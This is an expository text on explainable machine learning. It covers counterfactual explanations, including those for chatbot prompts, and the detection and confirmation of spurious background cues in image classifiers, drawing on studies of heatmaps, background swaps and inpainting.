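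Counterfactuals are still practical despite these results, which concern the worst case, mostly with yes-or-no features, and have little bearing on continuous ones such as income. Common search methods don't guarantee the nearest answer, but they often find useful ones. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the best one. That is usually enough for an applicant, who gains little from learning that she needed 26.25 more and not 27. But if a regulation required the nearest counterfactual, a lender with a large tree ensemble might have no way to show that it had complied.

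### Changing an input and changing the world

Wachter and colleagues' definition holds all the other features constant, but in real life they often change too. If the applicant takes a better-paid job and has to borrow 0.2 for a car for every extra 1 she earns, each extra unit of income gains her 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 points, so she needs a rise of about 30.9 instead of 26.25. If she instead uses half of each extra unit to pay off debt, each unit gains her 5.5 points and a rise of about 19.1 is enough. The advice to raise her income by 26.25 is wrong for her in both cases, even though it describes the model correctly.

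Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat features as independent. They argue that this is reasonable for finding errors in a file, since a clerk can mistype one number without affecting the rest, and that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain. This defence is less convincing for recourse, where a person wants to know how to change the outcome. In their diabetes example, the network would have given one woman a risk score of 0.51 if her serum insulin had been 154.3. She can't directly choose her insulin level, and a treatment that changed it might well change her blood glucose too.

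Karimi and others therefore search for actions and calculate their consequences with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature responds to the others. For the applicant, the action would be taking the new job, and the equations would be used to calculate the extra debt. Artelt and colleagues note that such models are often unknown, so someone has to estimate them from data or specify them with experts' help. They also call it alarming that no one has studied how hard causal counterfactuals are to compute, given how often people use counterfactuals where causes matter.

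*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods such as DiCE search a model trained on data. Their answers therefore reflect how that model works, including its use of suppressors. In the blood-pressure example from Haufe and colleagues, a thirty-year-old with a reading of 145 might learn that the model wouldn't have predicted the disease if he had been seventy. This is true of a model that corrects for age, but it would badly mislead him about the disease.

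Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out other assumptions behind this kind of advice. One is that distance in the data reflects effort. MADs of 15 for income and 10 for debt measure how much people differ, but not whether this applicant would find it easier to earn 15 more or repay 10. Another is that following the advice affects only this decision. Clearing a debt of 35 might use up savings that the bank's model doesn't include, and leave her unable to pay for an emergency.

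The advice also assumes that the bank will still use the same model when she comes back. If she clears her debt but the bank has meanwhile raised its threshold to 520, it will refuse her again with a score of 500. Some researchers look for robust counterfactuals, which work for every likely version of the model, but these can require larger changes. To be accepted at any threshold up to 520, she would need to raise her income by 31.25, and clearing her debt would no longer be enough. A bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, so that the bank, rather than the applicant, bears the consequences of changing the model.

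### Counterfactuals for prompts

Goethals and colleagues extend the idea to language models that generate text. A company might want to know which part of a prompt made its chatbot produce something toxic. A chatbot returns a whole document rather than one number, as a credit model does, so it is unclear what counts as a different outcome. Goethals and colleagues add a classifier that scores the generated text for one characteristic, such as toxicity, sentiment or political leaning, and treat the generator and classifier as a single system with the prompt as its input.

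The prompt still has to be divided into features. Goethals and colleagues mostly use single words, but use whole sentences in one of their three case studies. They usually replace the chosen parts with underscores, because deleting a word leaves no sign that anything was there. Replacing a word with a synonym is also possible, but it tests something different. In a request for a brutal review, changing "brutal" to "harsh" tests the effect of the word choice, while masking "brutal" tests the effect of asking for severity.

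Generated text also varies between runs of the same prompt, so the explanation has to describe a change in probability. Suppose 60 of 100 replies to a prompt are toxic. If masking one word reduces this to 10 of 100, the word clearly matters. If the number falls only to 52, the drop of 8 percentage points is only slightly more than one standard error, and repeating the runs might reverse it. Checking many combinations of words at 100 replies each soon takes a lot of computation.

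Goethals and colleagues suggest that these explanations could help people revise prompts and test systems for harmful behaviour. They assume a good enough classifier exists for the characteristic being explained. If a toxicity classifier flags any mention of a religious minority, the search may pick out the minority's name in the prompt even when the chatbot wrote nothing harmful about it.

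## Finding background cues in an image classifier

An image classifier can label animal photographs correctly by relying on the background instead of the animal. Accuracy on held-out photographs won't reveal this if their backgrounds resemble those in the training data, so researchers check heatmaps for high scores in places that shouldn't matter. Two cases made this use of attribution well known, one in which researchers planted the cue themselves and another in which heatmaps pointed to a cue already in a widely used dataset.

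### Snow and a photographer's tag

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features from Inception, an image network Google had already trained. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

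The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. Each student saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, classified as a husky, and a husky on snow, classified as a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named the snow or the background.

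| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The increase from 12 to 25 students who identified snow as a cue is large, but the task was easy. Nearly half the students had guessed snow before seeing the explanations, and both of the classifier's mistakes were clues that it relied on snow. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Every student also judged a classifier that did rely on snow, so we don't know how many, after seeing a sound classifier's explanations, would have wrongly concluded that it relied on the background.

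In the second case, the cue was in the training data by accident. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) used LRP to explain a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On some pictures of horses, LRP gave the high scores to a photographer's tag. The tag appeared on about 20% of the horse images in the training data (Hinns and Martens, 2025, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*).

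Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. The classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its picture, and it predicted "horse" when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car. These edits are better evidence than the heatmap because they measured the tag's effect on the prediction.

### From heatmaps to a list of candidates

A search for cues that nobody has named in advance can follow the same pattern:

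1. Choose images from each class, including some that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Compute a heatmap for each image, using the score of the class that the cue might support.
3. Measure how much of the total score falls outside the object, using a mask that marks the object's pixels.
4. Group the heatmaps across many images to find regions or things that keep getting high scores.
5. Write down each candidate cue as a claim that someone can test, such as "snow in the lower half of the picture raises the score for wolf".

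The number of images in the first step limits what the search can find. If 20% of horse photographs carry a tag, a random sample of ten has an 11% chance of containing no tagged photographs. If only 2% carry one, the sample needs about 150 photographs for a 95% chance of including at least one tagged photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues had a method for picking representative texts to explain, but they left open how to pick images.

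The share of the score outside the mask can be misleading because it depends on the background's size. Suppose a cow fills 30% of a picture and 60% of the total score, ignoring signs, falls on the background. The background has most of the score, but less than the 70% it would get if the score were spread evenly. The average background pixel gets 0.86 times the image's average, and the average cow pixel gets 1.33 times. A tag that covers 1% of the picture and gets 5% of the score has five times the average score per pixel but hardly changes the background's total, so it helps to calculate the score per pixel for smaller regions too.

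Even a region with a high score per pixel may not be a spurious cue. The network may need the pixels just outside the cow to find its outline, or it may be using the background as a suppressor. The fifth step matters because nobody can test "the background got 60%" by editing a picture.

### Methods that combine heatmaps

Nobody can review thousands of heatmaps by eye, and a single heatmap can't show whether a pattern recurs. The paper on the horse tag also introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters similar LRP heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few images from each cluster. Heatmaps that highlight a tag in the same corner can form their own cluster, even if most pictures of horses don't have the tag.

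Hinns and Martens point out that this clustering depends mainly on position. Suppose each heatmap has four scores, one for each corner of a picture. The heatmaps (9, 0, 0, 1) and (8, 1, 0, 1) are close together, but (0, 1, 9, 0) is far from both, even if the same tag caused all three. A tag that moves between the corners would probably end up in several clusters, and the person inspecting the clusters would have to notice that they have the same cause.

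Their own method, Segment Attribution Tables, groups scores by what the pixels depict. A segmentation model divides each image into named segments, such as "eyes" or "rock". The score of segment $k$, which has $Z_k$ pixels, is

$$\bar a_k = \left|\frac{1}{Z_k}\sum_{p \in k} a_p\right|$$

Averaging before taking the absolute value lets positive and negative scores cancel, so a segment ranks high only if most of its score has the same sign. The method then ranks the segments within each image and combines the results for many images.

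The method of combining scores across images matters for rare cues. Relative aggregation averages a segment's score over only the images that contain it, whereas absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts a missing segment as zero. In one of Hinns and Martens's tests, a watermark had a relative score of 0.0135 and the animal's mane had 0.0051. If the watermark were in a fifth of the images and the mane in all of them, absolute aggregation would lower the watermark's score to 0.0027, below the mane's.

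Hinns and Martens tried the tables on photographs of people performing six actions, each with a typical setting in the training data, such as rock walls for climbing. They trained one network on these data and a second on a mixture that included less typical settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person scored higher in the second network's tables, while rock, water and sea generally scored lower. The person still came first in only one of the six tables, which is consistent with most of the second network's training images also having the typical setting.

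To create a test with a known answer, they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs, varied the proportion of zebra photographs that had one, and trained a network on each version to tell zebras from horses. They explained every network's predictions on the same fully watermarked test images. The watermark stood out in the tables once 15% of the training zebras carried it. When 25% carried it, accuracy on clean and watermarked test images still differed by only 3.6 percentage points. At the extreme, the difference was 50 points, because the network predicted "zebra" for every watermarked picture and "horse" for every clean one.

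The tables therefore detected a shortcut before it had much effect on accuracy. But Hinns and Martens had given the segmentation model a list of twelve names to look for, including "watermark". The model can also choose its own segments, which would be a fairer test of whether the tables find a cue that nobody suspects.

Some cues have no name or visible outline. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally can't see how. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, propose a method called OSCAR for such cases. It compares three networks:

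- the network under test
- a baseline network trained for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute is balanced across the labels
- a network trained to predict the attribute itself

OSCAR divides every heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by average score, and takes each region's median rank over the test images. This gives one ranking of regions for each network. It then measures how well the tested network's ranking agrees with the attribute network's, after removing whatever the baseline explains. If $T$, $A$ and $B$ are the tested, attribute and baseline networks, this partial correlation is

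$$\rho_{TA\cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{TB}^2)(1-\rho_{AB}^2)}}$$

Suppose the tested and attribute rankings have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline. The partial correlation is only 0.02, so nearly all the agreement comes from regions that any network for this task would use. If the tested and attribute rankings instead have a correlation of 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.61, and the two networks seem to share something that the baseline lacks.

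Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair from 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, and only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The partial correlation with a network that predicts gender was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the network and the regions, and it fell as they added more people from the two small groups. They could read gender from the balanced network's internal features almost as accurately as from the biased network's, so finding information about an attribute inside a network is not evidence that the network relies on it.

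OSCAR is hard to apply to ordinary backgrounds because it needs a label for the suspected attribute, such as whether each picture of a cow contains grass, and images that are roughly aligned, as faces and brain scans are. With those labels, a simpler first check is to compare the network's accuracy on cows with and without grass. OSCAR adds a map of the regions that contribute to the agreement.

A different gap remains when a heatmap highlights sand behind a misclassified cow. It doesn't show which training images led the network to associate sand with camels. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, look for regions of the training images that influenced a test prediction. They first score how similarly a training image and the test image would change the network's weights $\theta$:

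$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. A positive $S$ means that learning from the training image also reduces the error on the test image. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the training image's pixels gives a heatmap over that image.

They illustrate the idea with a linear model of the rule $y = x_1 + x_2$. In all but one of the training cases, $x_2$ is 0. The exception is (0, $c$). For a test case (0, $t$), the model predicts

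$$\frac{t\,c^2}{c^2 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. With $t = 3$, $c = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, the prediction is 2.4. All of it comes from the second feature of the one exceptional case, and the method gives that feature all the credit.

In a PASCAL VOC training photograph of a person with a dog, the heatmap's high scores fell on whichever of the two the test image showed. Bacha and George also report that the method revealed small patches that acted as shortcuts, which conventional attribution missed. A developer could use such maps to decide which training photographs to inspect, though the method has the same weaknesses as the gradients it uses.

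### When nobody knows the cue

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on snow can check the heatmaps for it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the person reading the heatmaps has no such suspicion. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and planted one of three cues in a single class: a hospital tag, stripes, or a blurred background.

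A network counted as relying on its cue if adding the cue to images it had put in other classes made it move more than 85% of them to the cue's class. For the comparison networks, the figure was below 10% for every cue and class. This intervention established which networks relied on a cue without using any heatmap.

For images with the tag, the next table shows how similar each method's heatmap is to an ideal one that marks only the tag. The measure is the structural similarity index, on which two random images score below 0.1 and anything above 0.75 counts as high.

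| Images | Network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays | Doesn't rely on it | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays | Doesn't rely on it | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | Relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
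| Dog breeds | Doesn't rely on it | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The methods marked the tag in networks that relied on it, but marked it nearly as strongly in networks that ignored it. For dog breeds, plain gradients marked it more strongly in the network that ignored it. Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity in the networks that relied on the tag, but it also raised the most false alarms. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

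Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps on images without the cue, which may be the only images a developer has. They conclude that these heatmaps would not reveal the problem. The results for the tag are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' heatmaps was between 0.32 and 0.42, so they did differ. But a developer wouldn't have a sound network to compare with, and two networks can produce different heatmaps for many reasons.

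Their study with 200 people is more persuasive. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. One group saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user names, such as stripes. A third saw the training images with the most influence on the prediction, and a fourth saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

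| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Classifier with a spurious cue, no warning | Classifier with a spurious cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the bad classifier. SmoothGrad may have raised some doubts, since the people who saw it gave a median rating of 3, one point lower than the people who saw no explanation, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. With a warning, only the people who saw TCAV results rejected the classifier, and TCAV had already tested the right concept for them.

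These results are consistent with the husky study. The students in that study saw a large, obvious cue and two mistakes that it explained, and had to say how the classifier worked. Someone deciding whether to deploy a classifier doesn't usually get such helpful examples.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Lapuschkin and colleagues found high scores on the photographer's tag, and the classifier did rely on it. Their study does not establish that the tag got high scores because the classifier relied on it, since they did not compare this classifier with one for which the tag carried no information.

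Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, made this comparison. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and created three versions of the data:

- Confounded: a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats.
- Balanced: the same watermark on half of each class.
- Clean: no watermarks.

For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five sets of starting weights. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog photograph a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph. Guessing gives 0.5, and using only the watermark would give 0.80 on the confounded data.

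| Training data | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row shows that the confounded networks had learned the shortcut. They did worse on balanced data than on clean data because the watermark appeared on as many cats as dogs, so relying on it caused errors. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

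Clark and colleagues then took clean test photographs, made a watermarked copy of each, and used five methods to explain the network's predictions on both versions. Two were LRP variants, the ε-rule and the αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. The others were Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and Deconvolution, an older method that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU. They also applied an edge detector to each photograph to see what a method with no access to the network would produce.

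For every heatmap, they discarded the signs and calculated the relative importance of the watermark, or RIW:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average score per pixel in the watermark's area}}{\text{average score per pixel in the whole image}}$$

The watermark covers about 12% of the image, so an RIW of 2 means that it gets about 24% of the total score. If heatmaps mainly reflected what a network had learned about the classes, RIW should have been much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. It should also have been high there on clean photographs, because a missing watermark in the usual place is evidence for a cat. These are the averages for the watermarked photographs of cats:

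| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

The watermark got high scores in all three settings, and the highest came from networks trained on images without it. The edge detector, which doesn't use a network, gave it an RIW of 1.79. On the same photographs without the watermark, RIW was between 0.99 and 1.24 for every method and setting, so the heatmaps of the confounded networks showed almost no effect of its absence.

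Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in RIW each factor explained, as a percentage (R² × 100):

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| GradientSHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 67 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 54 | 3 | 15 |

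The middle column matters most for finding shortcuts, because it compares networks for which the watermark was informative with networks for which it wasn't. This difference explained at most 3% of the variation. Training explained more when the clean networks were included, between 8% and 31%. But this effect was in the wrong direction for finding shortcuts, because the watermark stood out most in the networks that couldn't have learned a shortcut from it. Moving the watermark to random positions gave similar results.

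To test why the watermark got high scores, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate. But with GradientSHAP and the ε-rule, adding the watermark now lowered RIW instead of raising it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. With Deconvolution and the αβ-rule, adding the watermark still raised RIW, which suggests that these two methods respond more to edges than to brightness.

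They found a similar pattern when the cue was the brightness of the whole picture. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles, with half the animals darkened and half the vehicles brightened. AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, a larger drop than with the watermark. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel a higher score in brighter pictures and a lower score in darker ones, whether or not brightness had been informative in training. The exception, deconvolution, gave lightness a higher score for both darkened and brightened pictures, but only in the confounded networks, as a method for finding shortcuts should.

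### How much the watermark result rules out

Clark and colleagues conclude that salience (bright areas and sharp edges) influences attribution far more than anything the network has learned does. The experiment is well controlled, but some of its design choices favour that conclusion.

Discarding the signs is one of them. Suppose four watermark pixels have scores for "dog" of +3, +2, +3 and +2 in a confounded network, and +3, −2, −3 and +2 in a balanced one. Without signs, both totals are 10. With signs, they are 10 and 0, and only the first network treats the watermark as evidence for a dog. Keeping the signs changed the conclusion about Integrated Gradients when researchers randomised a network's weights, and it might help here too. Clark and colleagues wanted their RIW scores to measure importance regardless of class, so those scores can't show whether it would. Their result does apply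 directly to the many published heatmaps that show absolute values.

The default reference also affects the scores. With black as the reference, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by its brightness. Suppose the output rises by 0.2 at a constant rate as a pixel goes from black to white. A pixel with a brightness of 0.9 then gets a score of 0.18. If the colour code is reversed, so that white is 0 and black is 1, the same pixel has a value of 0.1 and a slope of −0.2, so its score is −0.02. The picture and the network's behaviour are the same, but the score is one-ninth the size because the reference has changed from black to white. Both scores are correct, but they measure changes from different references. The choice of reference accounts for much of the brightness effect in methods that multiply by the input, and a better reference might reduce it.

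Clark and colleagues defend the defaults by arguing that these often follow the recommendations of the methods' original developers and keep the study consistent with that of Lapuschkin and colleagues. A developer searching for an unknown cue also can't tune a method until it finds the right region, because they don't know which region is right. This is a good defense for anyone running standard software, but it doesn't extend the result to methods that Clark and colleagues didn't test, such as LIME and Grad-CAM, or to networks other than the small convolutional ones they trained.

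The 3% figure also slightly understates the effect of the shortcut. Clark and colleagues calculated it over heatmaps with and without the watermark, and the watermark's presence accounts for most of the variation among them. For Integrated Gradients, when only the confounded and balanced networks are included, presence explains 70% of the variation and training explains 2%, which is about 7% of the remaining 30%. This is still far too little to classify a network from one heatmap.

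A high score on a harmless watermark doesn't necessarily mean that the heatmap misdescribes the network. The clean networks' AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced data, so the unfamiliar watermark disturbed their predictions. A balanced network might need the watermark's pixels to recover what lies underneath, which would make the watermark a suppressor. RIW doesn't measure how far the watermark moved each prediction, so it can't distinguish heatmaps that misdescribe a network from heatmaps that correctly show a disturbance. In either case, the high score doesn't tell the developer that the network has learned a shortcut.

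Hinns and Martens's zebra test is evidence that attributions depend on a network's training and not only on how salient a cue is. All their networks processed the same watermarked test images, so the watermark was equally salient for each, yet its rank rose as more of the training zebras carried one. To build their tables, they averaged the signed attributions within each segment, dropping the signs only afterwards, and compared the watermark with other named parts of the picture. However, they trained only one network for each proportion of watermarked zebras, and none that had seen the watermark equally often on horses and zebras. Adding such networks would show whether the watermark's rank depends on its link with the zebra class or merely on its presence in training.

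Comparing several networks on the same images is a sensible way to reduce the effect of salience, and OSCAR does this with its baseline. But developers must decide what to balance before they can build a balanced baseline, so the comparison is more useful for examining a cue they already suspect than for finding new ones.

Heatmaps are still useful for finding cues that a classifier might rely on, as long as those cues are then tested. In the husky study and the horse tag case, heatmaps highlighted a cue that the classifier did rely on. A false alarm wastes only the time spent testing it. A missed cue, such as a blurred background that doesn't stand out on any heatmap, is more serious because it never gets tested. The list of cues to test should therefore also draw on other sources, such as the backgrounds shared by images the classifier gets wrong, and records of which hospital or photographer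 supplied each image.

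## Confirming and removing reliance on the background

A heatmap can suggest that a classifier relies on the grass behind a cow. To find out whether it does, a developer has to run an intervention test, which means changing part of the image and seeing whether the prediction changes. The developer can keep the cow and change the background, or keep the background and remove the cow. Neither version uses attribution scores, so the test can confirm or refute the reliance that the heatmap suggested.

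### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) designed the test that most later ones follow. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, used software to separate the objects from their backgrounds, and recombined the parts in several ways. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 they trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes. Random guessing would score 11%.

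| Test images | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Same-class swap | Cut out and pasted | From another image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Random swap | Cut out and pasted | From an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Next-class swap | Cut out and pasted | Always from the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| Object only | Cut out | Black | 84.1% |
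| Black outline | Blacked out along its outline | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Black box | Under a black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |
| Tiled box | Under a rectangle of repeated background | Unchanged | 43.6% |

Their main measure is the background gap, the accuracy on same-class swaps minus the accuracy on random swaps, which here is 14.3 points. Accuracy drops 20.7 points from the original photographs to the random swaps, but cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which can also cause errors. Same-class swaps have these faults too, so comparing the two kinds of swap largely cancels them out. The network also did better with a black background than with a random one, so a misleading background hurt it more than a missing one.

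A developer can run the same test on a single class. Suppose a classifier gets these results on 400 (invented) photographs of cows:

| Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 380 of 400 | 95% |
| Same-class swap | 352 of 400 | 88% |
| Random swap | 280 of 400 | 70% |

The background gap is 88 − 70 = 18 points. The other 7 points of the fall from 95% come from the pasting or from losing the cow's own surroundings. If 84 of the 400 cows are recognised only on the same-class background and 12 only on the random one, the net loss is 72 cows, or 18 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the gap is far too large to be chance.

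The gap was 13 to 22 points for the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. They tested whether narrower classes or more training images explained the difference. Training on narrower classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly changed it, so the cause is still unknown.

Xiao and colleagues also compared the results image by image. A network trained on a smaller set of photographs needed the background for 35% of the test images, in that it classified the whole photograph correctly but not the same object on a random background. The background misled it on only 3% of the images. The 35% is probably too high, because the comparison doesn't account for errors caused by the pasting itself. Pasting objects onto other backgrounds from the same class lowered the same network's accuracy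 from 86.0% to 73.8%.

The paper's most quoted figure is that adversarially chosen backgrounds can make networks misclassify up to 87.5% of images. This means that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the available backgrounds made the network predict the background's class. It is a worst-case figure, and it grows with the number of backgrounds tried. If each background had an independent 1% chance of fooling the network, trying 200 of them would fool it at least once for 87% of objects. Some backgrounds were much more effective than that. The most effective insect background made the network predict "insect" for 52% of the other objects. The worst case matters to someone who expects an attacker to choose the scene, but the background gap is more relevant for ordinary photographs.

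### What removing the object leaves behind

Removing the object can be a purer test of whether a model relies on the background, but only if the object's shape is hidden too. Blacking out just the animal's pixels leaves its outline visible, and the model can use that as a clue. In the ResNet-50 results above, accuracy was 55.8% when the outline was visible and 34.0% when a black rectangle covered it. Some of this difference may arise because the rectangle also covers a strip of background around the animal.

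Even a rectangle covering the object reveals its size and proportions. Xiao and colleagues trained a network only on objects against black, so it never saw a background. It still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly, twice the rate of guessing. A background-only accuracy of 23% therefore does not by itself show that a classifier has learned anything about backgrounds.

One remedy is to fill the hole. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, did this for networks that recognise individual jaguars from their coats. Each network takes one of 371 test photographs and ranks the others by how likely they are to show the same animal. The score, from 0 to 1, is high when the right animal's photographs come near the top. The researchers used a generative model to paint jungle vegetation over each jaguar, and then calculated

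$$\text{background-to-foreground ratio} = \frac{\text{score on backgrounds with the jaguar painted out}}{\text{score on jaguars with the background cut away}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the network identifies jaguars as well from the background as from the jaguar itself. For five networks, the table compares this ratio with a cruder version that leaves a black, jaguar-shaped hole in the image.

| Network | Ratio with the hole left in | Ratio with the hole filled |
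|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2, trained on wildlife | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| DINOv3 (ViT) | 1.02 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| I-JEPA | 1.27 | 1.17 |

When the researchers filled the hole, the number of models with a ratio of at least 1 fell from 12 to 3 out of 102. The order of the models hardly changed, so the version with the unfilled hole was adequate for ranking them but exaggerated how much many of them could get from the background.

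Xiao and colleagues avoided generative models because inpainting can restore what was removed. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues used generative inpainting with instructions to paint only plants, and repeated it with three random seeds.

The ratio also needs careful interpretation because it can fall when either the score on backgrounds drops or the score on cut-out jaguars rises. After further training on cut-out jaguars, MiewID-MSv2's ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.31. Its score on backgrounds barely changed, from 0.151 to 0.148, while its score on cut-out jaguars rose from 0.292 to 0.472. The network had become better at recognising the jaguars themselves but could still identify them from the background about as well as before.

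A low ratio doesn't guarantee good results on real photographs either. One kind of training on cut-outs lowered the ratio of another wildlife network, MegaDescriptor, from 0.77 to 0.20. Its score on cut-outs doubled to 0.596, but its score on whole photographs rose only from 0.249 to 0.275. Reports of the ratio should include all three scores.

Any test that removes the object is also limited because it measures only what a network can do with the background alone. The swap test measures how much the background changes the network's answer when the object is in view.

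The mask itself can also change the prediction, a form of the missingness bias described earlier. Many classifiers divide the image into a coarse grid, compute class scores for each cell, and average them. In *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, Karjauv (2026) examined the scores of individual cells for a photograph of a garden spider on its web. When he covered the spider, some cells on the web switched from "spider web" to "garden spider", as if the web alone suggested a spider.

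He then painted the spider out with a generative model, and those cells predicted "spider web". Putting the same mask on the picture without a spider made some of them switch to "garden spider" again. The mask must therefore have caused at least part of the change, since there was no longer a spider to cover. This is only one class, but the control is easy to run and worth repeating with other objects, by applying the mask to a picture without the object and checking whether the prediction still changes.

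### How much newer models depend on backgrounds

Karjauv also ran five ImageNet classifiers on the standard validation photographs with the objects covered. In 24.6% to 37.9% of the images, depending on the classifier, at least one background cell still predicted the correct class. A classifier can still get such an image wrong, because it averages each class's scores over all the cells. Suppose a photograph of a spider is divided into four cells, which score 8, 0, 0 and 0 for "spider" and 3 each for "web". The first cell predicts "spider", but the averages are 2 for "spider" and 3 for "web", so the classifier predicts "web".

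When the object is visible, such grids do not reliably show which parts of the image the classifier uses. Two of the five classifiers, Swin and MaxViT, predicted the correct class somewhere in the background in about 90% of the uncovered images. Covering the object reduced this to 36% and 38%. Both are transformers, in which each cell contains information from the whole image, so most of the apparent evidence in the background had come from the object.

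In a more direct test of CLIP, a model that matches photographs with text labels, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025, *Concept Regions Matter*) took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes. They used an image-editing model to give each photograph 20 different backgrounds, such as a beach, a kitchen and a railway track. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no drop for some classes and more than 50 points for three. Across the 18 CLIP-family models they tested, accuracy on the new backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%.

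The 23.8-point difference is measured against the original photographs, with no equivalent of the same-class swap to show how much damage the editing did, so it is not a background gap. An editing model that draws a kitchen around a swan may well change the swan slightly too.

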